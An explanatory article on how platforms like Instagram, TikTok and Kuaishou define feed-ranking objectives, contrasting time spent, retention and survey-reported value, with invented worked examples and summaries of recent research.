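# How platforms define and disclose the objectives their feed-ranking systems optimise

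## What is a feed-ranking objective, and where in a platform is it set?

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform orders for one user at one moment. The simplest order is reverse-chronological, with posts from the accounts a user follows shown newest first. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X mostly use software that scores each candidate post for the particular user and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The *ranking objective* is the quantity that the company builds or tunes this software to increase. It could be the number of likes, the minutes people spend in the app, the share of users who come back next month, or the share who say in a survey that a post was worth their time.

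A question like "does this feed optimise for time spent?" often has several answers, because people inside a platform decide separately what the software should predict about each post, how much each prediction should count, and which changes to release to all users. A company can describe one of these decisions accurately and still leave a false impression of the others.

### One request, from billions of posts to a screen

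A request begins when a user opens the app or swipes down the feed. Users do this often. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, reports that a typical user's feed shows about 400 videos a day and that the user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

No platform can run its best model on every available post each time it ranks a feed, so ranking happens in stages, starting with fast, rough methods and ending with slower, more precise ones. Meta (2023) published an engineering account of these stages for Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for new things. In the first stage, retrieval, several fast methods each pick hundreds of candidates from a pool of billions, such as posts that are trending or similar to ones the user has liked or saved. A small neural network then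 cuts thousands of candidates down to the best 100. Engineers train this network to predict which posts the larger model in the next stage would place near the top, so the larger model's ranking criteria also affect which posts reach it.

For each of the 100 posts, the larger model estimates how likely the user is to click on it, like it, ask to see fewer posts like it, and so on. Each action or answer whose likelihood a model estimates is a *prediction target*. A formula combines a post's estimates into one score, and the system sorts the posts by score.

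After sorting the posts, Explore removes or demotes those that other models flag as potentially harmful, and it can apply rules such as never showing two posts by the same author in a row. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide to recommender systems by an expert working group, also describes moderation at the start of the process, when the platform removes posts that break its rules before it gathers any candidates.

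### The weighted sum

Engineers call the formula in the middle the *value model*. Usually it is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

Most of the predictions are probabilities, but some are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will probably spend on the post. A *weight* is the number the formula multiplies a prediction by. Unwelcome outcomes count against a post, so the "see less" term in Explore's formula has a minus sign. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sum of the same form for Instagram's main feed, with expected time spent among its predictions. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026) gives one for short video on Instagram and Facebook, where the predictions include likes, follows, shares and whether the user will watch for more than ten seconds. A leaked TikTok formula also has this form.

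Two invented posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed. The formula weights a like at 1, a reply at 10, and each expected second of viewing at 0.01.

| | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expected viewing time | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Score, viewing weight 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.06 = **0.76** | 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.48 |
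| Score, viewing weight 0.03 | 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.88 | 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.90 = **1.08** |

The photo wins at first. Raise the viewing weight to 0.03 and the video wins, though the posts, the user and the predictions are all exactly as before. (The order flips once the weight passes about 0.022.)

The example also shows why a list of weights alone is easy to misread. A reply has ten times the weight of a like, yet the two terms add almost the same amount to the cooking video's score because replies are much rarer. The viewing weight looks negligible only because it applies to a single second. The same weights can also affect different people's feeds differently. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's like prediction has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking, so a good part of the prediction reflects how often that person likes posts in general. The like term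 therefore counts for more in the feeds of people who like posts often.

Real value models are more complicated than a plain sum. Instagram's, for example, multiplies some groups of terms together. Some platforms instead train a neural network to produce the score directly. This moves the weighting decision to the training data, where, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute explains, someone must first assign a value to each kind of behaviour.

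Engineers also revise the objective frequently. When Twitter, now X, published its ranking code in 2023, Arvind Narayanan of the Knight First Amendment Institute noticed that the code did not include the weights. The company adjusts them so often that it stores them elsewhere, and it had to publish them separately. Chen and colleagues write that adding a term to Instagram's ranking formula is a configuration change that engineers can ship in hours and remove just as quickly.

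### Four levels

A platform can set an objective at any of four levels. At the *prediction level*, engineers choose which actions and answers the models estimate. At the *weighting level*, they choose how much each estimate adds to the score. At the *release level*, managers decide which changes to the system reach all users. At the *stated-purpose level*, the company tells the public what the feed is for.

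The release level is the least visible to outsiders. Before a platform changes its ranking for everybody, it normally runs an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get the changed system and analysts compare their behaviour with that of users who kept the old one. The platform uses a *launch metric* to decide whether to release the change. Most teams also watch guardrails, which are measures that a change must not make noticeably worse. *SlimPer* (2026), for example, lists integrity, diversity and recency as guardrails for a new Instagram ranking model, alongside the engagement gains from its launch. A *team goal* is a target the company uses to judge a product team, such as a certain percentage rise in a measure by the end of the half-year, and it influences which changes people choose to build.

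Three families of measures come up often at this level. *Engagement* is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, though some writers use the word only for actions on individual posts. *Time spent* is the number of minutes a user spends in an app or on a post. The term is particularly confusing because it can refer to a prediction about one post, a result in an A/B test, or a target for a whole company. Even within a test, the result depends on where time is measured. One change that Chen and colleagues studied affected time in the Instagram feed several times more than time in the app overall.

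*Retention* is whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. Companies don't want to wait months for a test result, so they use quicker measures instead. *SWIM* (2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, has two core test measures, total time in the app and a seven-day retention figure. *RankMixer* (2025) uses the average number of days each user was active during the experiment. Instagram often uses the number of sessions, which is harder to inflate by reshuffling posts because it counts separate visits.

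Now suppose an invented app, Plaza, announces: "We do not optimise for time spent." Its models predict likes, replies and shares, and nothing about viewing time. Its formula weights those three predictions. But Plaza releases a change only if the change raises average daily minutes per user. One month the team tries three weights for replies:

| Reply weight | Change in daily minutes | Decision |
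|---|---|---|
| 10 (current) | – | replace |
| 15 | +0.6% | release |
| 20 | −0.2% | drop |

The next month the team does the same with shares, then with likes. After a year of this, every weight has been chosen because it kept people in the app longest. Plaza's announcement is true at the prediction and weighting levels but false at the release level, which matters most because the release rule produced the weights.

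Conversely, a rival might give predicted viewing seconds a large weight in its formula but release only those changes that bring more users back after four weeks. "Time spent is not our goal" would then describe its release rule fairly but its formula poorly. In a similar real case, one term in Instagram's value model rewards posts on which the viewer will probably spend longer than the average for that post, and Meta approved the term because it raised sessions by 0.066%.

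Statements of purpose tend not to specify the weights or the release rule. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a page for users, explains that posts the system predicts "will provide more value for you" appear higher. But Meta's engineers describe the value model's score as their approximation of the value a post brings to a user. If "value" on the public page means that score, the sentence would be true whatever the weights were. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* is more concrete. It states that the last ranking stage orders posts by the likelihood of engagement, such as a like or a save. This describes the predictions used to rank posts but doesn't specify the release rule.

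### Why experiments set the weights

A company that wants people to come back next month finds its weights by trial and error. It may seem odd that it doesn't instead predict how each post affects the chance that they return, and rank posts by that prediction.

*Ranking by Engagement* (Tom Cunningham, Integrity Institute, 2023) points out that a single post's contribution to retention can never be observed directly, only inferred from experiments. Likes happen within seconds, millions of times a day, so a model can learn from them. Platforms therefore predict quick actions such as likes, then look for the combination of them that improves retention.

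They cannot do this reliably by simulation either. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes an attempt at Facebook. Researchers replayed past sessions through the News Feed ranking system with altered value models, added up the predicted comments and other actions, and compared the totals with live tests of the same settings. The simulated and live results were correlated, but the simulation tended to overestimate the effects, and its error grew as the settings moved further from the current ones. This is probably because a replay does not account for people's limited time and attention.

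That leaves live testing, and Meta has largely automated it. An engineer names the weights to tune, one goal metric to maximise, and limits on how far certain other metrics may fall. The software tries a batch of settings on random groups of users, fits a statistical model to the results, uses the model to pick the next batch, and repeats. With many weights and a goal that responds only faintly, this can take more than a month. In effect there are two optimisations, one inside the other:

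- for each request, show the posts with the highest weighted sum of predictions;
- over weeks of tests, choose the weights that make the goal metric as high as possible within the limits.

Platforms use the goal metric to choose the numbers in the ranking formula, so it has a better claim than the formula to be called the real objective, even though it need not appear in the formula itself. In 2019, Letham and Bakshy gave a measure of "meaningful interactions" as an example of such a goal for News Feed. YouTube's engineers wrote in a 2016 paper, quoted by Cunningham, that their ranking objective was "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results".

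Instagram's records from 2026 show that what a ranking formula predicts can differ widely from the reason for including it. One term predicts whether the viewer will share a post outside Instagram. Meta approved it, in a bundle with other changes, on the basis of a 0.030% rise in sessions, so sharing was a means to more visits. The time-spent term was also approved for its effect on sessions. When Chen and colleagues tested it again after eight more weeks of tuning, it had almost no effect on sessions but still raised time in the feed by about 0.2%, and it remained in production.

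A feed's ranking can also change while its weights stay the same. Srinivas and colleagues compared versions of Instagram's short-video ranking that had identical weights and differed only in how the system assembles the list, so even a full table of the weights would not have shown the change. The new method searches more possible sequences and counts each video's value in proportion to the chance that the user is still watching when it comes up, which favours videos that keep people watching. Time spent rose by 0.69%.

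A platform may optimise for something other than time spent. The six Instagram terms that Chen and colleagues studied passed on four different metrics: three on sessions, and one each on feed time, posts shown, and a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Meta released the term that passed on this last measure even though it cut feed time by 0.118%. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) note in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees typically choose weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own qualitative judgement of what works. The metric behind a launch is therefore strong evidence of an objective, but only weak evidence of what the whole system optimises when it comes from a single launch.

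People within a company may also have different goals. Cunningham argues that leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. Individual teams often get short-term engagement targets mainly because those are easier to measure. Most changes move retention and engagement in the same direction, so it is hard to tell which takes priority until they conflict. Time spent also helps determine whether a model is worth its computing cost. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) explains that doubling this cost might be worthwhile for a 1% rise in time spent on the app, but probably not for 0.05%. By then Instagram was launching more than ten models a week, which meant hundreds of such decisions a year. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accordingly asks platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge their product teams, as well as the weights.

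## How does ranking for time spent differ from ranking for what users say they value?

Likes, viewing minutes and return visits record what people do. A preference inferred from behaviour is a *revealed preference*, and one that a person expresses when asked is a *stated preference*. A platform can rank a feed by either, and the two often put the same posts in a different order.

A feed that ranks purely for time spent estimates how many seconds the user will spend on each post and shows the highest numbers first. A feed that ranks purely for *user-reported value* estimates how the user would answer a question such as "was this post worth your time?" and shows first the posts most likely to get a yes. Real feeds mix many predictions, but the pure cases make the difference easy to see. Here are five invented clips, with estimates for one user:

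| Clip | Expected viewing time | Chance of "worth my time" | Place by time | Place by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street argument | 55 seconds | 25% | 1 | 4 |
| Bread-making lesson | 48 seconds | 70% | 2 | 3 |
| Celebrity rumour | 40 seconds | 20% | 3 | 5 |
| Friend's baby news | 12 seconds | 90% | 4 | 1 |
| Train strike notice | 8 seconds | 80% | 5 | 2 |

The user watches the top two clips in the time order for 103 seconds and, on average, would call about one of them worthwhile. The top two in the value order take 20 seconds, and the user would probably call both worthwhile. The bread lesson does well in both orders. If the platform adds the two estimates, counting a 100% chance that the user would call a clip worthwhile as 60 seconds of viewing, the bread lesson comes first with 90 points and the argument second with 70.

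Ranking by survey answers is also flawed, because a yes counts the same whether the clip was mildly useful or the best thing the user saw all week. A feed of short, pleasant, forgettable clips could therefore score very well.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model mathematically how the time users spend on a platform can differ from the value they get from it. They assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any failure in the model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from a profit motive. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

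The model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the clip on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. A visit goes like this:

1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all. It knows how visits usually go, including how often the impulsive self takes over.
2. After each clip, the impulsive self reacts first. With probability *p* the clip appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.
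3. If the clip does not appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self chooses whether to stay.
4. After each clip there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. While it does, a clip is worth *v* to it on average. Once it has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to it.
5. Every clip also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

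The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) clips on average. It then has to sit through another *p*/(1 − *p*) clips, on average, before the impulsive self lets go. This gives two formulas for anyone who opens the app:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness, the quality that makes people want to keep consuming content, increases the time a user spends on the platform and reduces the benefit they get from it. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away, so time spent and benefit are both zero.

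In an invented example, a clip is worth 1.5 while interest lasts, the time it takes to watch is worth 1, and the reflective self wants ten clips (*q* = 0.9).

| Feed | Clips wanted | Extra clips | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (*p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Fairly moreish (*p* = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish (*p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
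| Not moreish, but interest lasts longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The platform can measure session length but not net benefit to the user. If an A/B test shows that sessions have grown from 10 clips to 14, the user's net benefit may have risen from 5 to 7 or fallen from 5 to 1, and the test result is the same in both cases.

The fourth row corresponds to the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes the app. As moreishness rises, sessions get longer until visiting is no longer worthwhile, and then the user stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

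People often enjoy moreish content on reflection too. Suppose that in the example above each clip's value rises with moreishness, from 1.5 at *p* = 0 towards 1.9 at *p* = 1. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, the user's benefit rises from 5 to 6 and sessions grow from 10 clips to 11. After that, sessions keep growing but the benefit falls, reaching zero at about 18.6 clips. A platform that kept raising *p* to lengthen sessions would therefore help its users at first, then eliminate the entire benefit.

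The model is deliberately simple. Clips are independent draws from one pool, and using the app today does not change what the user wants tomorrow, so the model leaves out habit.

### When the two objectives agree

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the feed with the greatest benefit, then the longest-session feed is more moreish, or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per clip, or both. Their example of the second case, which requires no loss of self-control, is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. In the numbers used above, a padded feed might keep the user interested for 20 clips worth 1.2 each. The session doubles in length, but the benefit falls from 5 to 4.

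The two objectives nearly agree if no available feed is very moreish and all offer about the same value per clip, because more time then mostly means that the user found more things worth watching. A formula gives the most a user can lose when a platform maximises time under these conditions. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.1, every feed's value per clip is within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best possible feed has ten-clip sessions, the user loses at most about 1.2 out of a benefit of around 5. Nearly all of that loss comes from the small differences in value, which add up over the clips in a session.

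A platform can check whether it is close to these conditions without ranking by survey answers. It can ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also makes people want more of it. The platform can also suggest a break during a session. If many people leave as soon as the suggestion appears, they had probably already wanted, on reflection, to stop.

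### Why platforms rank by engagement

Cunningham gives a simpler reason for ranking by engagement, which is that it brings people back. He says engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9% more daily active users over the long run than chronological feeds, and their users spend 10–99% more time.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, with representatives of seven large platforms. Multiple platforms had kept some users on chronological feeds for long periods, and those users came back less often and spent less time, with effects lasting months or years. The comparison feeds were the companies' full production systems, which combine predicted engagement with many adjustments for quality. The experiments therefore show that the whole system beats a chronological list on these measures,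 but not that predicted engagement would do so by itself.

Cunningham also argues that posts with high predicted engagement are often lower in quality. He defines quality by measures that do not depend on the viewer, such as whether a headline is misleading or a fact-checker has rejected the claim. Engagement measures a person's immediate reaction, which is enough to judge a joke but not a factual claim. Suppose honest publishers pick their most clickable headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers pick from everything they can invent. The most clickable headlines will then be false more often than average. Readers learn to be sceptical of these headlines but keep clicking because some are true.

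Company data show that highly engaging posts often score badly on quality, but part of that pattern may come from how posts are selected. If a platform already demotes low-quality posts, it will show only the ones whose predicted engagement is high enough to offset the demotion. Low quality and high engagement would then be correlated among the posts people see, even if they were unrelated in the full pool. Cunningham raises this problem himself, but Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants still thought there was often sufficient evidence of a real conflict between engagement and quality.

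Cunningham reports that demoting clickbait and similar posts usually raised long-run retention. So even a platform whose only goal is retention has a reason to give up some engagement for quality.

### Is retention a fair proxy for value?

Retention has an advantage over time spent because, in the two-selves model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit but only the reflective self can begin one. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how many people visit and how often, as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are a warning sign.

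Measuring retention also helps identify mistakes that short tests miss. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality adjustments than everyone else's. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it had classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group. Launch tests typically run for one or two weeks, so they would have ended before either result reversed.

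But a return visit shows only that the user expects the app to be better than the alternative, not how much better. When the feed in the table above becomes very moreish, the benefit to a user whose time is worth 1 per clip falls from 5 to 1, but this user keeps coming back. For a user whose time is worth more, at 1.2 per clip, the benefit falls from 3 to below zero, and this user leaves. Retention falls when the second user leaves, but it doesn't reflect the first user's larger loss. It also wouldn't reflect a loss to people who stay because their friends are on the app and they have no comparable alternative.

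The argument for retention also assumes that the reflective self decides when to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues mention one exception, posts that friends share through other services, which bring people in without their having chosen to visit. Habit could be a much bigger exception. If people open an app forty times a day without thinking, return visits have the same defect as viewing time. Retention is still better evidence of value than session length, but it works best as a test of whether a feed is bad enough to drive people away.

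Cunningham finds that reducing what he calls sensitive content, such as abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics, often lowers retention, and that users asked about such content are often fairly positive about it. When retention and survey answers both favour keeping the content, the case against it has to rest on something else, such as its effects on other people.

### What people choose when they build a feed

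*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but had not engaged with the high-quality sources more while scrolling.

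In an interview, each participant then chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. The participant built an ideal feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts, ranking some and throwing out others. The researchers measured how similar each feed was to a ranking of the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. They did the same for randomly generated feeds.

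The participants' feeds resembled the engagement order less than the random feeds did (*t* = −2.819, *p* = 0.01, Cohen's *d* = −0.669, a medium-sized difference). Participants tended to rank the most popular posts lower or leave them out. If they had ignored popularity, their feeds should have been about as similar to the engagement order as the random ones. Eleven participants named trustworthiness or accuracy as a guiding value, and five named entertainment.

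This striking result is weak evidence about what people want from their own feeds. Kim and colleagues had participants choose for fictional users to reduce the pressure to look good, but deciding what somebody else ought to see invites more high-minded choices, so the task may have replaced one distortion with another. They also excluded four people who showed no gap between coins and clicks, because they were studying how people understand the gap, not how common it is. The engagement order was a single popularity ranking, whereas a real feed predicts what each user will do. Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement-driven one, two of them on purpose. One explained that a company's goal would be to keep people on the site as long as possible.

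Describing a preference is harder than arranging 15 posts. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half got written advice on what to consider and wrote a second description. A language model built a feed from each description, choosing from up to 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds without labels.

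| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview (main study) | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After written advice (main study) | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| After an interview (earlier pilot) | 40% | 22% | 38% |

The interviews helped in the main study (*p* = 0.004), while written advice made no reliable difference. People were evenly split in the pilot, which had 102 participants across both conditions and used an earlier version of the interviewer. Every comparison was between two feeds based on stated preferences, so the study cannot show whether people would prefer either one to an engagement-ranked feed. It does show that a person's first attempt at saying what they want leaves a lot out. One participant asked for sports news without mentioning a preference for American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts,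 and got mostly soccer.

Scoring each post separately will not detect problems with the feed as a whole, such as too little variety. In the pilot, participants approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feeds and 60% of those in the original feeds, yet did not prefer the interview feeds overall. Some found them too narrow, and people in the main study made the same complaint, with one calling the feed "extremely repetitive".

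### Objections to relying on stated preferences

A common worry is that people give aspirational answers, asking for documentaries and then watching street arguments. The coin experiment fits this description, but Cunningham reports evidence that survey answers are more than good intentions. Answers to most such questions are highly correlated with engagement, and adding a prediction of them to a ranking formula tends to raise retention beyond what engagement predictions achieve. How aspirational the answers are probably depends on the question. "Was this clip worth your time?" is about something the person has just seen, so it leaves less room for wishful thinking than "What would your ideal feed contain?"

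What users say they value depends on how the question is worded. According to Cunningham, platforms often try several versions of a question and keep the one whose results best match their internal measures of quality and sensitivity. This is how they end up with awkward questions such as whether a post is "good for the world". A company that does this can truthfully say that it ranks by what users tell it, even though it chose the question because it produced the answers the company wanted. The wording matters because people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", so a question about value to the viewer does not measure accuracy.

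Preferences also change as people are asked about them. Popowski and colleagues saw participants adopt the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them, and concluded that people partly construct their preferences during the conversation. Interviewed participants also rated their original feeds more harshly than the other group did. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, argue that people cannot state such preferences on demand and need repeated chances to work them out. They tested this on YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. All participants could tell a browser extension what they wanted to see more or less of, but only some were prompted to reflect while they scrolled. The prompted group revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, against 0.14 for the rest, and wanted 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, against 20.3%. With so few participants,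 the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the unprompted group made almost no revisions, which suggests that a settings page alone will not keep a feed in line with what people want.

Cunningham recalls engineers arguing that users reveal their preferences by engaging, and that judging quality on their behalf is paternalistic. Asking users what they value seems to avoid this because they make the judgement themselves, but when their answers conflict with their clicks, the platform still has to choose which to follow.

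Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, and they give no weight to what the impulsive self enjoys. Their results depend on this assumption. In the very moreish feed above, the user watches four extra clips, and each reduces the benefit by 1, from 5 to 1 in total. If the passing enjoyment of each extra clip counts for 0.6, the benefit falls only to 3.4. If it counts for more than 1, the longer session leaves the user better off. Someone who watches silly videos for an hour after a hard day may not be making a mistake, even if they would tell a survey that it was a waste of time.

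The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) also defines value by what the reflective self wants, which it describes as users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats the settings users choose as the best evidence of this, and surveys, or predictions based on them, as alternatives where few people use those settings. It also proposes that outsiders survey users about regret to check whether a platform is serving them. In the two-selves model, regretted time directly measures moreishness, because it is the difference between how long people stayed and how long they wanted to stay. Minimising it would be a poor ranking objective, though, because a feed too dull for anyone to open would produce no regret.

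## How are survey answers turned into a ranking signal?

A platform that wants to rank by user-reported value has very few answers to work with. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that people click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. But the ranking system must score every candidate post, including posts that nobody has rated.

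Platforms survey a small sample of users, adjust the results for who answered, and train a model to predict how any user would answer about any post. The prediction then enters the value model with its own weight, alongside the predictions of likes and shares.

### Choosing the question

The wording of the question determines what "value" means in the formula. Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys at TikTok. In one, people say whether they liked a recent video. In the other, they say whether it is suitable for TikTok and, if not, pick a reason such as violence, hate or spam.

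In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large platform's video feed. They collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question, from 18 countries. They tried to predict whether each respondent would return the next day, first from behavioural and demographic data alone and then with the survey answer added.

| Answer added to the forecast | Correct forecasts, all users | Correct forecasts, users with little history |
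|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely the user is to return for more posts like this | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| How well the video matches the user's interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference, which is not very surprising because it comes close to asking people to forecast their own behaviour. A company that chooses its question based on this evidence is using the survey to pursue retention. Someone might well expect to come back for more celebrity rumours and still think watching them is a waste of time.

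The answer scale matters too. Participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said it is hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A decent post can easily be "worth your time", so that wording does little to separate decent posts from excellent ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

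### Correcting for who answers

Some bias comes from which posts people are asked to rate. Kuaishou shows its questionnaire only after a user has watched at least seven seconds of a video or half its length. Respondents have therefore seen enough to judge, but the survey leaves out videos that people skip immediately, which are probably the ones they like least. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys at random, including after skipped videos. Even with random surveys, people rate only posts that the existing ranking system has chosen for them, so the platform learns little about the posts it currently ranks low.

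Then most people ignore the survey, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. The usual remedy is *inverse propensity weighting*, which means counting each answer in proportion to how unlikely that person was to give one. In an invented example, a platform shows a yes-or-no survey to 20,000 people:

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the survey | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answered | 300 (3%) | 100 (1%) |
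| Said yes | 240 (80% of answers) | 40 (40% of answers) |
| Weight per answer | 1 ÷ 0.03 = 33.3 | 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 |

The raw answers give 280 yeses out of 400, or 70%. With the weights, each group counts equally and the figure falls to 60%.

TikTok estimates these probabilities for each person with a separate model, and one of its most useful inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. Yu and colleagues tested whether the weighting improved predictions of who would answer "I don't like it". Their score was the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen dislike above a randomly chosen other answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall score rose from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of people least likely to respond, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855, but that figure is based only on the few of them who answered.

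Weighting works only if people who answer the survey resemble those who don't, after the platform adjusts for the traits it can measure. If people respond mainly when a video has annoyed them, adjusting for age, country and activity will not remove the bias.

Weighting also doesn't help with careless answers, which Yu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If a fifth of respondents tap yes or no at random, a video that 90% of people value will appear to have 82% approval, and one that 10% value will appear to have 18%. The videos stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks, so small differences become harder to detect.

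### Predicting the missing answers

Engineers usually simplify the answers first. Bakhshi and colleagues reduced five options to two, counting "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two negative options as no, which removed the distinction between mild approval and enthusiasm. They dropped the neutral answers because including them made the model worse at distinguishing yes from no.

Their model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs include the ranking system's existing estimates of how likely the user is to like the video or take other actions, along with information about the video and the user's past responses to similar content. The model might learn, for example, that a long expected viewing time combined with a low chance of a like tends to go with a poor survey answer.

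Predicting survey answers largely from behaviour limits what surveys can add. Bakhshi and colleagues found that people's answers to the question about returning had little statistical overlap with their likes, shares and other behaviour, and took this as a sign that the answers contain new information. But a model can recover only the part of that information that its inputs reveal. If two videos have identical inputs, the model will predict the same answer for both, even if the user would love one and regret watching the other.

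Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically correlate at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). The prediction for any one post is therefore only a little better than a guess, but it can still improve a feed slightly on average because the platform applies it to a very large number of posts.

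Kuaishou's engineers worried that the few survey answers would barely influence a model trained on far more clicks and viewing times. They gave the survey data its own parameters inside the ranking model and used each new answer to adjust the model's main output directly. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short-video feeds, proposes combining many kinds of feedback to infer a hidden preference rather than optimising for a single survey target.

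### Adding the prediction to the score

TikTok's published formula adds a weighted sum of the predicted survey answers to the scores for likes, follows and so on. A weight can be negative, as it would have to be for the prediction that a user will call a video inappropriate.

Bakhshi and colleagues use thresholds instead. A video gets a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a yes is above 0.76. If the chance is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to how far below it is. Videos between the two thresholds are not adjusted. The upper threshold was set so that 80% of the videos above it would actually get a yes, but the lower one so that only 60% of the videos below it would get a no. Leaving out neutral answers, the user would therefore have rated about four in ten of the demoted videos well.

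They do not disclose the size of the boost or the demotion. In this invented example, the boost is 0.05 and the demotion is 0.2 times the shortfall:

| Video | Score before | Predicted chance of yes | Adjustment | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.036 | 0.964 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.970 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.80 | +0.050 | **0.980** |

The survey prediction reverses the order. If both numbers were a tenth as large, A's final score would be 0.996 and C's would be 0.935, and the user would see the videos in the original order. In both cases, the company could say it uses survey feedback to rank videos.

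### "Worth your time" and valued watch time

In May 2019, Facebook announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) that it had asked people which posts were worth their time and would now favour links it predicted they would find worthwhile. It extended this to photos and videos in August. The predictions drew partly on the engagement a post had already received. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced tests of further questions, such as whether a post was inspirational and whether people wanted more or less of a topic. Engagement would remain one of many signals.

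Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook test in which the company added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. People often rate misinformation as worth their time, but they probably favour it less in survey answers than in clicks and shares, so moving some weight from engagement to surveys reduces its views.

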